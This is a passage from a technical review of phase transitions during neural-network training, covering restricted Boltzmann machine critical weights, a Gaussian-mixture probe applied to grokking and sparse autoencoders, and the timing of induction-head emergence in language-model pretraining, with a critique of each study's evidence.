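The linear RBM learns every axis above this threshold, but its distribution never splits. With σ² = 1, its variance along a mode is 1/(1 − w²), and w stops growing when this variance equals λ. For λ = 4, w stops at 0.87. A larger λ brings w closer to 1, but w never reaches 1 because the variance would be infinite there. The units of a binary RBM can only be −1 or +1, so its variance stays finite and w can pass 1, at which point the distribution splits in two.

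### The critical weight

Bachtis and colleagues solved a case with two clusters. Each data point has N units with values ±1 and tends to resemble either a fixed pattern or its negative. If m is the overlap with the pattern, the probability of a data point is proportional to exp(βNm²/2), where β is 1/T. The data form one cluster around m = 0 when β is below 1 and two clusters at m = ±m₀ when β is above 1, where m₀ = tanh(βm₀).

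An RBM with one hidden unit learns from these data. Once its weights align with the pattern and share the same size w, it generates examples from the same formula, with w² in place of β. Its distribution therefore splits at w = 1, and training ends at w = √β, where the model matches the data. If the data form a single cluster, √β is below 1, so the model does not split. Annealed clustering differs because its centres eventually separate on any data.

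Before the split, the weights grow along the pattern as exp(m₀²t). If the initial weights are random with scale s₀, the split comes at about

t ≈ ln(√N/s₀)/m₀²

This has the same form as the escape time of the attention heads, with m₀² as the curvature.

With two hidden units and four clusters, the RBM goes through two transitions. The clusters lie at ±(η₁ + η₂) and ±(η₁ − η₂), so the principal axes of the data are η₁ and η₂, not the cluster centres. From a symmetric starting point, the hidden units have weights Aη₁ + Bη₂ and Aη₁ − Bη₂. A grows faster, and the distribution splits along η₁ while the two units are still nearly identical. When B reaches its own critical value, each half splits again. B corresponds to d, the separation between two hidden units in the derivation of the pitchfork. If η₁ covers three quarters of 10,000 visible units, the data have a temperature of 0.25 and s₀ is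 0.01, the formulas give split times of roughly 12 and 40 units.

Specialization in the sense used here therefore begins with the second transition. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) describes the same order in RBMs trained without a teacher, where the weights first form a single mode and the next transition breaks this arrangement. Later transitions are harder to interpret as a loss of symmetry between units.

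Most practical RBMs use units with values 0 and 1. Converting them to ±1 divides the weights by 4, so β = w²/16 and the critical singular value is

w_c = 4

The critical value of w, 4, doesn't depend on the data, though the data determine whether w reaches it and how soon. In clustering, the variance of the data sets the critical temperature. The calculation assumes a single mode and no biases. Bachtis and colleagues expected biases to raise the critical value slightly without changing the type of transition.

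### Genomes, digits and faces

The genome data record whether mutations are present at 805 positions in each person's DNA. The data form clusters that correspond to continental origin. During training on these data, the singular values rose abruptly, one after another. As the largest passed 4, the generated examples began to separate into two groups, and they split further along a second direction as the next singular value rose.

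To locate the first transition more precisely, the researchers measured the *susceptibility*, N_v(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨m⟩²), where N_v is the number of visible units and m is now the projection of a generated example onto the first mode. It shows how strongly the model would respond to a small push in that direction. Mean-field theory, in which each unit responds only to the average of the others, predicts that it grows as

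χ ≈ 4/(w_c² − w²)

For w_c = 4, this gives about 1 at w = 3.5, 5 at 3.9 and 50 at 3.99. On the digits, the measured susceptibility followed this curve over several powers of ten, with the critical value as the only adjustable number. The table lists the critical values used for the three datasets.

| Dataset | Visible units | Critical singular value | β at the transition (predicted: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
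| Faces (CelebA) | 2,025 to 16,384 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 196 to 3,136 | 4.45 | 1.24 |
| Human genomes | 201 to 805 | 5.25 | 1.72 |

The predicted critical singular value is accurate for faces, 10 percent too low for digits and 24 percent too low for genomes. Biases would raise the critical value, but nobody calculated by how much, so the theory did not predict the exact values for digits and genomes.

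A finite network cannot have an infinite susceptibility, so a true phase transition has to become sharper as the network grows. *Finite-size scaling* tests whether it does so at the predicted rate. With N = √(N_vN_h), where N_h is the number of hidden units, mean-field theory gives

χ = √N φ(√N |β − β_c|)

for some function φ that is the same at every size. At the critical point, the susceptibility grows as √N, and the range of β over which the transition is blurred shrinks as 1/√N. From the smallest to the largest digit network, N increases 16-fold, so the susceptibility should be four times as high and the blurred range a quarter as wide. Bachtis and colleagues rescaled their measurements in this way, using the theoretical exponents, and the curves for different sizes coincided near the transition, especially for the larger networks. The same scaling worked for the faces and genomes.

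This is strong evidence that the first split is a second-order transition of the predicted type. However, the researchers varied the size by changing the resolution of the same data, and enlarging a digit from 28 to 56 pixels across adds no new features. This suits the test, which needs data with the same structure at every size, but it doesn't show what happens when larger data also contain finer detail.

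There is less evidence for the later transitions, because Bachtis and colleagues did the scaling test only for the first one. On the digits, the susceptibility of each of the first ten modes rose steeply as that mode's singular value approached 4, though the critical point differed slightly between modes.

### How much the theory foretells

The predicted directions are accurate enough to be useful in training. Close to each transition, the random updates that generate examples take increasingly long to settle (critical slowing down), which makes the gradient estimate less accurate. Béreux and colleagues avoid the first transitions by computing the principal axes before training and building them into the weights. On strongly clustered data, this gave much better models than ordinary training.

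But the match with the principal axes does not last. In the genome experiment, the first two modes followed the axes for a while, then diverged from them as the network learned better ways to encode the data. Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2018), in *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics*, attribute the later course of learning to interactions between the modes, which the linear theory leaves out.

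The critical value also doesn't give the number of training steps needed to reach it. It describes the distribution that an RBM generates with its weights frozen, as in the Hopfield network that Essex and colleagues studied. Predicting the step requires knowing the path of w during training, and a formula for that path exists only in the solvable cases. On real data, the path depends on the training method. The main experiments used 100 rounds of sampling for each weight update. With 10 rounds and different sampling starting points, the time course changed, but the cascade still occurred.

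Whether the transition is continuous or abrupt depends on what changes. Clusters appear continuously as an RBM trains, but Béreux and colleagues explain that raising the temperature of the trained model can make them vanish abruptly. The researchers therefore generate examples by moving between saved stages of training, which works better than moving between temperatures.

### Weights that align and outputs that split

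Two later analyses separate events that occur together in the RBM experiments. Xu, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2025), in *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gave rigorous equations for training an RBM with a few hidden units on noise that contains a few hidden directions. They proved that the RBM can begin to find a direction once there is enough data for the main axis of the sample to do so, which is when αν² > 1 in the earlier notation. With less data, a split would only follow noise, as in clustering.

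Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, solved a model without hidden units, whose examples are points on a high-dimensional sphere. At first, its weight matrix is random and its eigenvalues form a continuous band. An eigenvalue leaves the band when its eigenvector starts to align with a direction in the data, which happens at time

t = −(2/γ) ln(1 − √(γ/η)/c)

Here γ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, 1/η is the level of training noise and c is the strength of the direction. For γ = 0.5 and η = 2, a direction of strength 2 emerges at t = 1.2 and one of strength 1 at t = 2.8, while a direction weaker than 0.5 never emerges. Unlike an escape time, the emergence time doesn't depend on a small initial displacement, because the data act on the weights directly rather than in proportion to their current size.

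Alignment does not guarantee that the generated examples will concentrate along the new direction. That requires a second transition, which never happens if the penalty is strong enough. Tulinski and colleagues found a similar state in Boltzmann machines trained on protein sequences, where the weights contained modes that hardly appeared in the generated sequences until the researchers lowered the sampling temperature. Their theory also shows that too little sampling during training can prevent the second transition. The protein experiments agree with the theory only qualitatively.

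Eigenvalues also leave a random band in supervised networks. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, derived this for a linear student that learns a teacher with a single mode. For a square weight matrix with initial scale σ and a step size ε below 1, their equations put the transition at step

t_c = ln(1 + σ)/(−ln(1 − ε))

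which is about 69 for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01. Yet nothing abrupt happens to the student's function at that step. Its share of the teacher's weights is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which rises smoothly from the start and is one half at step 69. The transition marks when the feature becomes detectable in the spectrum of the weights, so a sharp change in a spectrum is not by itself evidence of a sharp change in behaviour. Park and colleagues found similar spectral alignment in nonlinear networks trained on real data.

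### What a transformer lacks

Part of the temperature argument carries over to a transformer. An attention head passes its scores through a softmax, so doubling the scores sharpens its attention just as halving the temperature sharpens soft cluster assignments. But a transformer has no energy function that gives the probability of a whole text in terms of one weight matrix. Tomihari and Karakida (2025) point out in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* that the known energy functions for attention typically require symmetric weights, a single head and continuous updates. They relaxed the first two requirements, but only under other restrictions on the weights. Such an energy function would also describe how token vectors change from layer to layer with fixed weights, not how the weights change in training.

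The many layers of a transformer also rule out a universal critical value like 4. A head's scores depend on the product of its query and key weight matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the head's function unchanged, so neither can have a critical singular value of its own. A threshold for the product would still depend on the vectors from earlier layers, which change during training.

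A few separate modes also dominate the weights of a large language model less clearly than those of an early RBM. *Diffract* (2026) tracked attention weights in a language model with a billion parameters. Their singular values start out like those of a random matrix, and after 20 billion tokens of training they begin to form a power-law tail, in which large values become gradually rarer without a clear gap. Large modes are still important in finished models. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) removed the singular values above the random band from the language model Mistral-7B, and its scores on three benchmarks fell nearly to chance. Removing the same number from inside the band did less damage, but the damage was not negligible. Neither result shows that a new ability appears when a mode leaves the band.

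*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tried to use such a threshold during training, applying it to the path of the weights in two small transformers over short windows. Every singular value of the path exceeded the theoretical noise threshold at least eightfold in every window, so there was no crossing to signal a transition.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, described each layer's representation of a document by two numbers: how distinct the document is from others, and how many directions its tokens vary in. As a document passed through the layers, these numbers settled in a small central region in eight trained models but drifted away from it in most of 156 untrained versions. Song and colleagues treat training as a transition between these two patterns. They located the boundary by measuring where untrained and trained models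 end up, whereas the RBM's critical value of 4 is derived from its energy function alone.

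## A mixture model attached to a network during training

A transformer lacks the energy function of a restricted Boltzmann machine, but its hidden activations can be treated as a dataset. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) fits a Gaussian mixture to these activations while the network trains. The mixture has the same critical precision as in annealed clustering, and Yang proposes that concepts become available to the network when the mixture passes that precision. This is the most direct attempt to use the clustering result to forecast training.

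### The probe and its moving threshold

A probe is a small model trained on a network's activations to measure something about them. Yang's probe is a mixture of K Gaussians, usually ten, with equal weights, separate means and one shared precision β. At each training step, the probe adjusts its means and β to better fit the current activations z. Its gradients stop at the activations, so the network trains exactly as it would without the probe.

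When all the means sit at the average activation, they become unstable at the precision already derived for clustering. The only difference is that the covariance now changes as the network learns, so the threshold moves:

β_c(t) = 1/λ_max(Cov z(t))

Yang's indicator is the ratio β(t)/β_c(t), usually reported as its natural logarithm, which is negative before the crossing and positive after it. Computing the indicator requires no labels.

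On artificial data, the probe behaves as the theory predicts. The lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian, computed numerically, changed sign at 1/λ_max to four decimal places. As β rose, the means separated visibly only at about 1.3 times the threshold. When Yang lowered β, they merged within 4 percent of the threshold. In a test with an autoencoder that was also learning, β reached β_c at about step 300 and the means separated soon afterward.

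### Why the precision crosses the threshold

Yang proves that β and β_c cross at some finite time under three hypotheses about their long-run behavior: (1) β doesn't decrease and stays above some constant c, (2) β_c doesn't increase on average, and (3) β_c stays below c. The proof also requires β to start below β_c. The difference β − β_c is then negative at first and positive later, so it must pass through zero if it changes continuously. This argument doesn't use the second hypothesis, and it doesn't show when the crossing happens.

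The starting condition depends on the probe as much as on the network, because Yang sets the initial value, log β = −2.5, intending it to be below the threshold. This value is not always low enough. For an untrained image network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the log ratio is already about +3.9.

The other hypotheses amount to assuming that β ends up above β_c. It usually does, for the same reason that an ordinary mixture fit "self-anneals" when it learns its own width. While the means are merged, the best precision is the inverse of the average variance, β* = d/tr(Σ), where d is the number of dimensions, Σ is the covariance of the activations and tr(Σ) is their total variance. The threshold β_c is the inverse of the largest variance. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so β* is at least β_c, and the two are equal only if the variance is the same in every direction.

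The precision of a probe therefore moves toward a value above the threshold whenever the points it is fitted to vary more in some directions than in others, whether or not they form clusters. In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the largest variance is about 380 times the average, so the best single Gaussian has about 380 times the critical precision.

One of Yang's controls shows that the ratio β/β_c does not distinguish two clusters from a single round Gaussian. At the same ratio, the means moved about 27 times as far apart on the two clusters as on the Gaussian, where they separated in a random direction.

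Language models are harder still, because their raw activations start beyond the threshold. On Pythia-160M, the log ratio was about +2.6 before the probe's first training step. In a small GPT model trained from scratch, it was between +2 and +3 at initialization, even when the probe had only one component. A mixture with one component cannot split, so a positive ratio there is not evidence of separable structure. Yang attributes the unevenness to very unequal word frequencies and to random mixing in the untrained layers, and advises against attaching the probe directly to a language model to look for a crossing.

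### An early crossing and late generalization

The main test uses *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples quickly, performs at chance on other examples for thousands of steps, and then suddenly gets those right. A standard task for studying grokking is modular addition, where the network receives two numbers and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by a prime p. Yang trained one-layer transformers with p = 97 on 30 percent of all possible pairs, with three random starts for each setting. The optimizer applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

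Yang also measured *NC1*, the spread of activations within a class relative to the spread between classes. A class here is all the pairs with the same answer. A low NC1 means the activations form tight, well-separated groups. Unlike the ratio, NC1 requires labels.

At a weight decay of 1.0, the probe's β crossed β_c at about step 37. The network had memorized its training examples by about step 253 but did not generalize until about step 8,900. NC1 stayed near 10^6.7 for most of that time, then fell to about 10^2.4 within a few hundred steps as test accuracy rose. Yang interprets the long plateau as a slow escape from a saddle. On this reading, the crossing makes the network able to generalize, and weight decay determines how long the escape takes.

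The crossing came at step 36 or 37 whatever the weight decay, while the time to generalization changed more than sixteenfold:

| Weight decay | Mean step of generalization | Fitted step | Error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 151,987 | +3% |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 65,006 | −26% |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 39,554 | +4% |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 21,152 | −6% |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 14,006 | −16% |
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 9,047 | +2% |

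In the fitted power law, escape time is proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23, so halving the decay makes the escape time about 2.3 times as long. Yang describes the fit as accurate to about 10 percent at every level of decay, but it is off by 26 percent at 0.2 and 16 percent at 0.7. The error at 0.2 could be due to chance, since the three runs there had a standard deviation of about 27,000 steps. On the paper's demonstration page, Yang calls the exponent an "empirical fit, not a theoretical prediction".

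### What the indicator adds to a forecast

Yang argues that the indicator and the weight decay, both available at step 100, together forecast whether a network will generalize and roughly when. The indicator adds almost nothing to this forecast. In three runs with no weight decay, the crossing occurred at the usual step but the network never generalized, and the log ratio ended at 6.07, higher than in any run that did generalize. All the differences in the forecast come from the weight decay, which the experimenter knows before training starts.

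In other settings, the crossing can move later while generalization moves earlier. When Yang trained on half of the pairs instead of 30 percent, the crossing came at step 54 instead of 37, but generalization came at step 1,250 instead of 8,900. The crossing preceded memorization in every setting, so it cannot mark a point at which the network has learned the training set and can begin to generalize.

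Part of the crossing time comes from the probe itself. Its optimizer, Adam, changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step as long as the gradient keeps the same sign. The probe's learning rate for log β is 0.01, and log β rose from −2.5 to −1.62 in the first 100 steps, almost the maximum speed. At step 37, β was therefore about 0.12, which means λ_max had reached about 8.5. By step 100, λ_max was 47.

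These numbers allow a rough estimate of when the crossing would have happened under other settings. If β had stayed at its initial value of 0.082, the crossing would still have happened before step 100, because the network's activations were spreading so fast. If log β had started at −6, the probe would have needed over 200 steps to catch up, and with a tenth of the learning rate, over 1,000. A higher starting value would have made the crossing earlier, possibly at step zero. The early crossing reflects real, rapid growth in the variance of the activations, but its exact step depends on the probe's settings.

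### The separation of the probe and that of the network

To explain the lag, Yang uses the pitchfork equation with added noise:

dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ + noise

Here α is a positive constant and ε is the separation between the probe's means. Close to the threshold, ε grows slowly, so a visible split should appear some time after the crossing. But the delay in the experiments is in NC1 and test accuracy, which are properties of the network that the probe cannot affect. When Yang varied the number of probe components from 2 to 50, the network generalized at step 8,500 in all five runs because its training was identical.

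The probe's own split should take much less time than the 8,900-step plateau. Each coordinate of a mean can move about 0.005 per step. At step 100, the standard deviation of the activations along their main axis was about 6.9, so a mean could travel that far in 120 to 1,400 steps, depending on how many coordinates contribute. The mixture's Hessian does not explain the rest of the plateau, which needs an explanation in terms of the network's own loss.

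In an appendix, Yang tries to connect the two by adding weight decay to the equation. Near ε = 0, the growth rate becomes β − β_c plus a term proportional to the decay. Without decay, the rate is still β − β_c, which is positive after the crossing, so the equation predicts that the network escapes in a finite time. Yang interprets the control runs as showing the opposite. The appendix also gives β − β_c as between 0.0001 and 0.001, but the measured values give about 0.18 at step 100.

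### The runs without weight decay

Yang stopped the control runs at 50,000 steps, which is too early to tell whether those networks would never generalize or were only slow to do so. Networks with a decay of 0.1 needed 147,167 steps on average, so they too would have seemed never to generalize if stopped at 50,000.

Networks without weight decay can also get stuck for a known numerical reason. A classifier gives each possible answer a score and passes the scores through a softmax. Once the network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, without changing any answer. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that the correct score eventually becomes so large that the computer rounds the others away when it adds up the softmax. The loss is then exactly zero, the gradient for the correct answer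 vanishes, and learning stops.

In one experiment, replacing the softmax with a function that grows more slowly let networks that had been stuck at chance generalize without weight decay. In another, removing the part of each gradient that only rescales the weights largely eliminated the delay, and a transformer trained on modular subtraction reached full test accuracy within 400 steps. Both results suggest that much of the plateau comes from the growth of the scores and can be explained without a clustering threshold.

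Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, confirmed the rounding error and rewrote the calculation to avoid it while keeping the softmax. With standard 32-bit numbers, the error begins when the correct score exceeds the other scores combined by about 16.6. On a task with squared numbers and no weight decay, test accuracy fell from 61 to 23 percent at around step 1,250 with the standard calculation, but kept rising to 85 percent with the corrected one. The correction also made networks with a weight decay of 1.0 generalize sooner, so the error can lengthen the plateau as well as prevent escape from it. How much the error affected Yang's runs depends on the precision used to calculate their loss.

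### Weight decay as a clock

Several other analyses derive a delay that shrinks as weight decay grows, without reference to clusters. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves linear models in which some weight directions have no effect on the training predictions. Memorization leaves the weights displaced along these directions, and only weight decay pulls them back. The remaining error on new examples then shrinks at a rate proportional to ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ). Kim found the same scaling in modular addition.

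*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) also derives a delay proportional to 1/λ and tests it on small one-layer transformers. Exponential decay fit the individual runs well, but at about a quarter of the rate expected for plain gradient descent. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) uses the overall size of the weights as the predictor. At a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to generalization sevenfold, but the size of the weights at generalization stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

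Yang's exponent is not fixed by the task either. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) used the same prime and learning rate, with ten random starts at each weight decay. Networks generalized at about step 12,700 with a decay of 0.1 and at about step 2,100 with a decay of 1.0, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.8. At a decay of 2.0, only three of the ten networks generalized, and at 5.0 none did, so no power law can hold over the whole range.

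A delay with this timing can occur without any change in the network's representation. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews models with fixed features, in which only the output weights learn, that generalize late and on the same 1/(ηλ) schedule. The representation in Yang's networks does reorganize, since NC1 falls by four orders of magnitude, but the effect of weight decay on the timing does not establish that an unstable mixture is the cause. The weight-size accounts also have an exception, because the weights in Prieto and colleagues' experiments without weight decay grew substantially while the networks generalized.

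A useful early signal should come sooner in networks that will generalize sooner. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports such a signal, based on how much the result of two gradient updates depends on their order. In 11 runs on a language-like task, the step at which this quantity began to rise and the step at which the network generalized closely fit a power law (R² = 0.99). By contrast, Yang's crossing stays near step 37 whether generalization takes 9,000 steps or 147,000.

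### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, give a rival account in which the symmetric state never becomes unstable. They study networks trained with constant random noise until they reach equilibrium. The control parameters are therefore the amount of data, the noise level σ² and the number of hidden units, not training time.

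In their model of modular addition, each hidden unit's weights are a sum of waves over the numbers from 0 to p − 1, and a unit specializes when one of these waves becomes large. Let r be the size of a wave. When the waves for the two input numbers are equally large, the negative logarithm of its probability is proportional to

r² − ua²r⁴ + gr⁶

where u increases as the noise falls, a is the share of the task that the network has not yet learned, and g is a small constant from an extra penalty on large weights. These are the same three powers as in the subcritical pitchfork with a stabilizing term. The difference is that the coefficient of r² is fixed and positive, so r = 0 remains a local minimum at every noise level. A search for a negative eigenvalue at the symmetric state would find no threshold.

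The transition comes instead from a second minimum at a larger r, which becomes as deep as the one at zero when σ² falls to about 0.227. As some units move to it, the network learns more of the task, a shrinks, and the advantage of moving disappears for the remaining units. Specialized and unspecialized units therefore coexist, like droplets in a vapour, until σ² falls to about 0.175, when all the units have specialized. Over this range of noise levels, the unlearned share falls from 1 to about 0.7.

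Rubin and colleagues also tested a second model, in which the network has to learn a function with a linear and a cubic part. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. The cubic part appeared near σ² = 0.18, more sharply in larger systems, and the measured distribution of weights agreed well with the theory. This is solid evidence for a first-order transition at equilibrium, but it is less directly connected to grokking. The modular-addition calculation uses every possible pair as training data, leaving no unseen examples to test for delayed generalization, and an equilibrium theory cannot predict how many training steps generalization takes.

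Researchers still disagree about what type of transition occurs in grokking. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) surveys the competing claims, including an argument that grokking is a slow, glass-like relaxation with no phase transition. The answer matters for Yang's method because the probe's threshold marks only a loss of stability. If a network's specialized state lies far from the symmetric state, as in the account by Rubin and colleagues, the network's own transition need not involve a loss of stability.

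### Early signs in a sparse autoencoder

Yang's most useful result concerns which features a model will learn. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rebuilds each activation vector of another model as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called *atoms*, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret language models, hoping that each atom responds to one recognizable thing. Yang trained autoencoders with 2,048 atoms on layer 6 of Pythia-160M for 20,000 steps, allowing 64 atoms to be active on each token (a word or word fragment).

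The measure of quality is *purity*. For each atom, Yang took the 100 tokens that activate it most and computed the share with the most common part of speech among them. An atom that responds only to verbs has a purity of 1. Yang then ranked the atoms by purity at various stages and compared each ranking with the final one:

| Training step | Rank correlation with final purity |
|---|---|
| 46 | 0.03 |
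| 178 | 0.06 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 464 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

At step 1,000, or 5 percent of training, the correlation averaged 0.41 over three runs. The tenth of atoms ranked highest at that point had an average final purity of 0.82, and the lowest tenth averaged 0.47. A random set of 100 tokens has a purity of 0.22. The paper's abstract reports that the top atoms reach 12 times the baseline, but it uses a baseline of 1/15 because there are 15 parts of speech. That is too low, because purity is the share of the largest class, and nouns alone make up 21 percent of the tokens. The top atoms are less than four times as pure as a random set and about 40 percent purer than the average for all active atoms, which was 0.58 in one run.

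The effect is fairly robust. It persisted when Yang compared only atoms that respond to tokens of similar frequency, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.51. It also held for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 atoms, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.41. A researcher could use it to pick out promising atoms early, although a correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation in the final ranking unexplained. Purity also covers only grammatical categories, so it would miss an atom that responds to the names of cities, for example.

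Its connection to bifurcation theory is weaker. When the merged components of a mixture separate, small initial differences determine where each one goes. Yang calls the corresponding process in autoencoders a "feature lottery". But an autoencoder's atoms start with different random weights, so they are never merged in the first place. Yang models each atom as a separate noisy pitchfork bifurcation and proves that its direction tends to persist if the noise and the coupling between atoms are weak enough. This predicts a positive correlation but not its size, and any features that settle gradually would also produce a positive correlation.

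The timing is more specific evidence. The correlation stayed near zero for about 200 steps and began to rise around step 261, when NC1 peaked. But Yang defines the onset by this peak, so the agreement shows that the two measurements change together, not that the theory predicted the step.

### Single runs as a warning of collapse

Yang also proposes the ratio as a warning that training is going wrong. Yang tested this on DINO, a method that trains an image network without labels by making it match a slowly updated copy of itself. DINO needs several safeguards to prevent the network from giving every image the same representation. Yang removed or changed one setting at a time and compared each run with a healthy one over 50 epochs (passes through the data).

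When Yang removed a step that sharpens the copy's outputs, the log ratio differed from the healthy run by 0.5 at epoch 2. Cluster accuracy fell noticeably behind only at epoch 10, and it ended at about 25 percent, compared with 55 percent in the healthy run. But a smaller batch size also moved the log ratio by about 0.5 at epoch 2, and that run ended with higher accuracy, about 70 percent, so a deviation of this size doesn't indicate whether the network will get worse. The two most damaging changes made the network collapse from the start, so Yang could not use them to test whether the log ratio gives early warning.

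In another experiment, Yang took a partly trained network and made the copy follow it immediately instead of slowly. The log ratio rose from 6.22 to 8.12 within one batch. The probe's β can change by only about 1 percent per step, so almost all of the rise must come from λ_max, which grew nearly sevenfold. Monitoring the largest variance of the activations would have given the same warning without a mixture model.

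Each condition had only one run, so it is unknown how much healthy runs differ and therefore how often the indicator would raise a false alarm. Yang also chose the thresholds for a "deviation" after seeing the results. Another reason for caution is that *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used a label-free indicator based on spectra as one of the indicators for forecasting when abilities appear in individual training runs, and it failed a confirmation test. Yang presents the collapse experiments as a proof of concept and calls for tests with many runs. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication or published reply.

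## Attention heads in language-model pretraining

Among transitions in language models, those involving attention heads have the most precisely known timing. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, two kinds of specialized head appear within a short stretch of training: induction heads and heads that follow grammatical relations. A theory can be tested on whether it predicts when these heads appear.

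### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If token B followed token A earlier and A has just appeared again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next. This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first adds information about the preceding token to each position. The induction head then uses that information to attend to the position after the earlier A and copies the token there. The mechanism works for any A and B, even random tokens.

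Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave the first account of how these heads form. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability developed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed and the training loss had a small bump in the same window. One-layer models, which can't combine heads from different layers, formed no induction heads.

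Olsson and colleagues tested whether the heads caused the improvement by changing the architecture so that a single layer could perform the function of both heads. Barez and colleagues recount that one-layer models then learned in context, and that deeper models did so earlier than before. Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence for large models. They also warned that dangerous behaviour could emerge just as abruptly.

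Later work found induction heads forming after as few as 64 million tokens, so the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not general.

### An equation for the onset

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that predicts when in training induction heads emerge, based on the training settings. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B (the number of text chunks in each weight update) and the context length C (the number of tokens in each chunk). They also included six publicly available Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

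Induction heads were detected by showing each model a random sequence twice and measuring how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. Over training, the best head's score on this measure stayed near zero, climbed steeply and then levelled off. Three straight lines were fitted to this curve, and the first corner was taken as the onset.

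Across 35 models, the number of updates before the onset was approximately

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T ≈ 574,000

The paper prints T as 750,000, but its fitted intercept of 13.26 is the logarithm of about 574,000. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For the Pythia models, which used a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts updates by 23 percent but raises tokens by 55 percent. Doubling the context length cuts updates by 35 percent and raises tokens by 30 percent. This helps explain why studies that count only tokens disagree about the timing.

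Model size had no detectable effect on the onset. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. Between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters, that interval is consistent with the onset shifting by almost a factor of two in either direction. The six Pythia models share one batch size and one context length, so all the evidence above 350 million parameters comes from a single configuration.

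On a logarithmic scale, the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.98. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts contain the product of B and C, which varied about 4,000-fold. As a fairer test, Aoyama and colleagues used cross-validation. They fitted the formula to 28 models, predicted the number of updates for the other seven, and repeated this until every model had been held out. The formula explained 77 to 93 percent of the variance in the held-out models.

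The equation is an empirical regularity that nobody derived from a bifurcation. Aoyama and colleagues assumed a power law and fitted its exponents by linear regression, without identifying any state that becomes unstable. The exponents depend on the definition of onset. If onset is the point where the model starts to rank the correct token first, they become 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context length. The equation has no term for learning rate because Aoyama and colleagues used the same rate for all the models they trained themselves.

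### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

Induction heads are useful only if the text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in models with context lengths of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and more than 95 percent of text chunks that short contain no repeated pair of tokens.

They then separated two properties of the text. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. *Reliability* is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as the first time. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. The reliability is therefore 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

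Aoyama and colleagues trained 50 models on artificial text that had the pair statistics of natural language but a chosen frequency and reliability of repetition. Induction heads formed only on one side of a boundary, along which a lower value of either property had to be offset by a higher value of the other. Reliability mattered more. At a frequency of 10 percent, heads formed at every reliability tested except 10 percent, while at a reliability of 10 percent they formed at none of the frequencies tested. Text with 10 percent frequency and 70 percent reliability contains as many repeated pairs as text with 70 percent frequency and 10 percent reliability, but only the first produced induction heads.

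A third experiment used nine artificial languages. By the attention measure, induction heads never formed when each token was independent of the one before it, however often pairs repeated. Close to the boundary, it also mattered whether words fell into categories whose members behave alike, and whether a few words were very common and most were rare, as in natural language. At a frequency of 10 percent and a reliability of 30 percent, only the language with both properties produced induction heads.

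Frequency and reliability are control parameters in the strict sense, because they stay fixed throughout a training run. The boundary may therefore be a true bifurcation. However, Aoyama and colleagues stopped every run at a billion tokens, so the boundary may instead separate models that learn by then from models that would need longer.

### Whether the solvable models imply the equation

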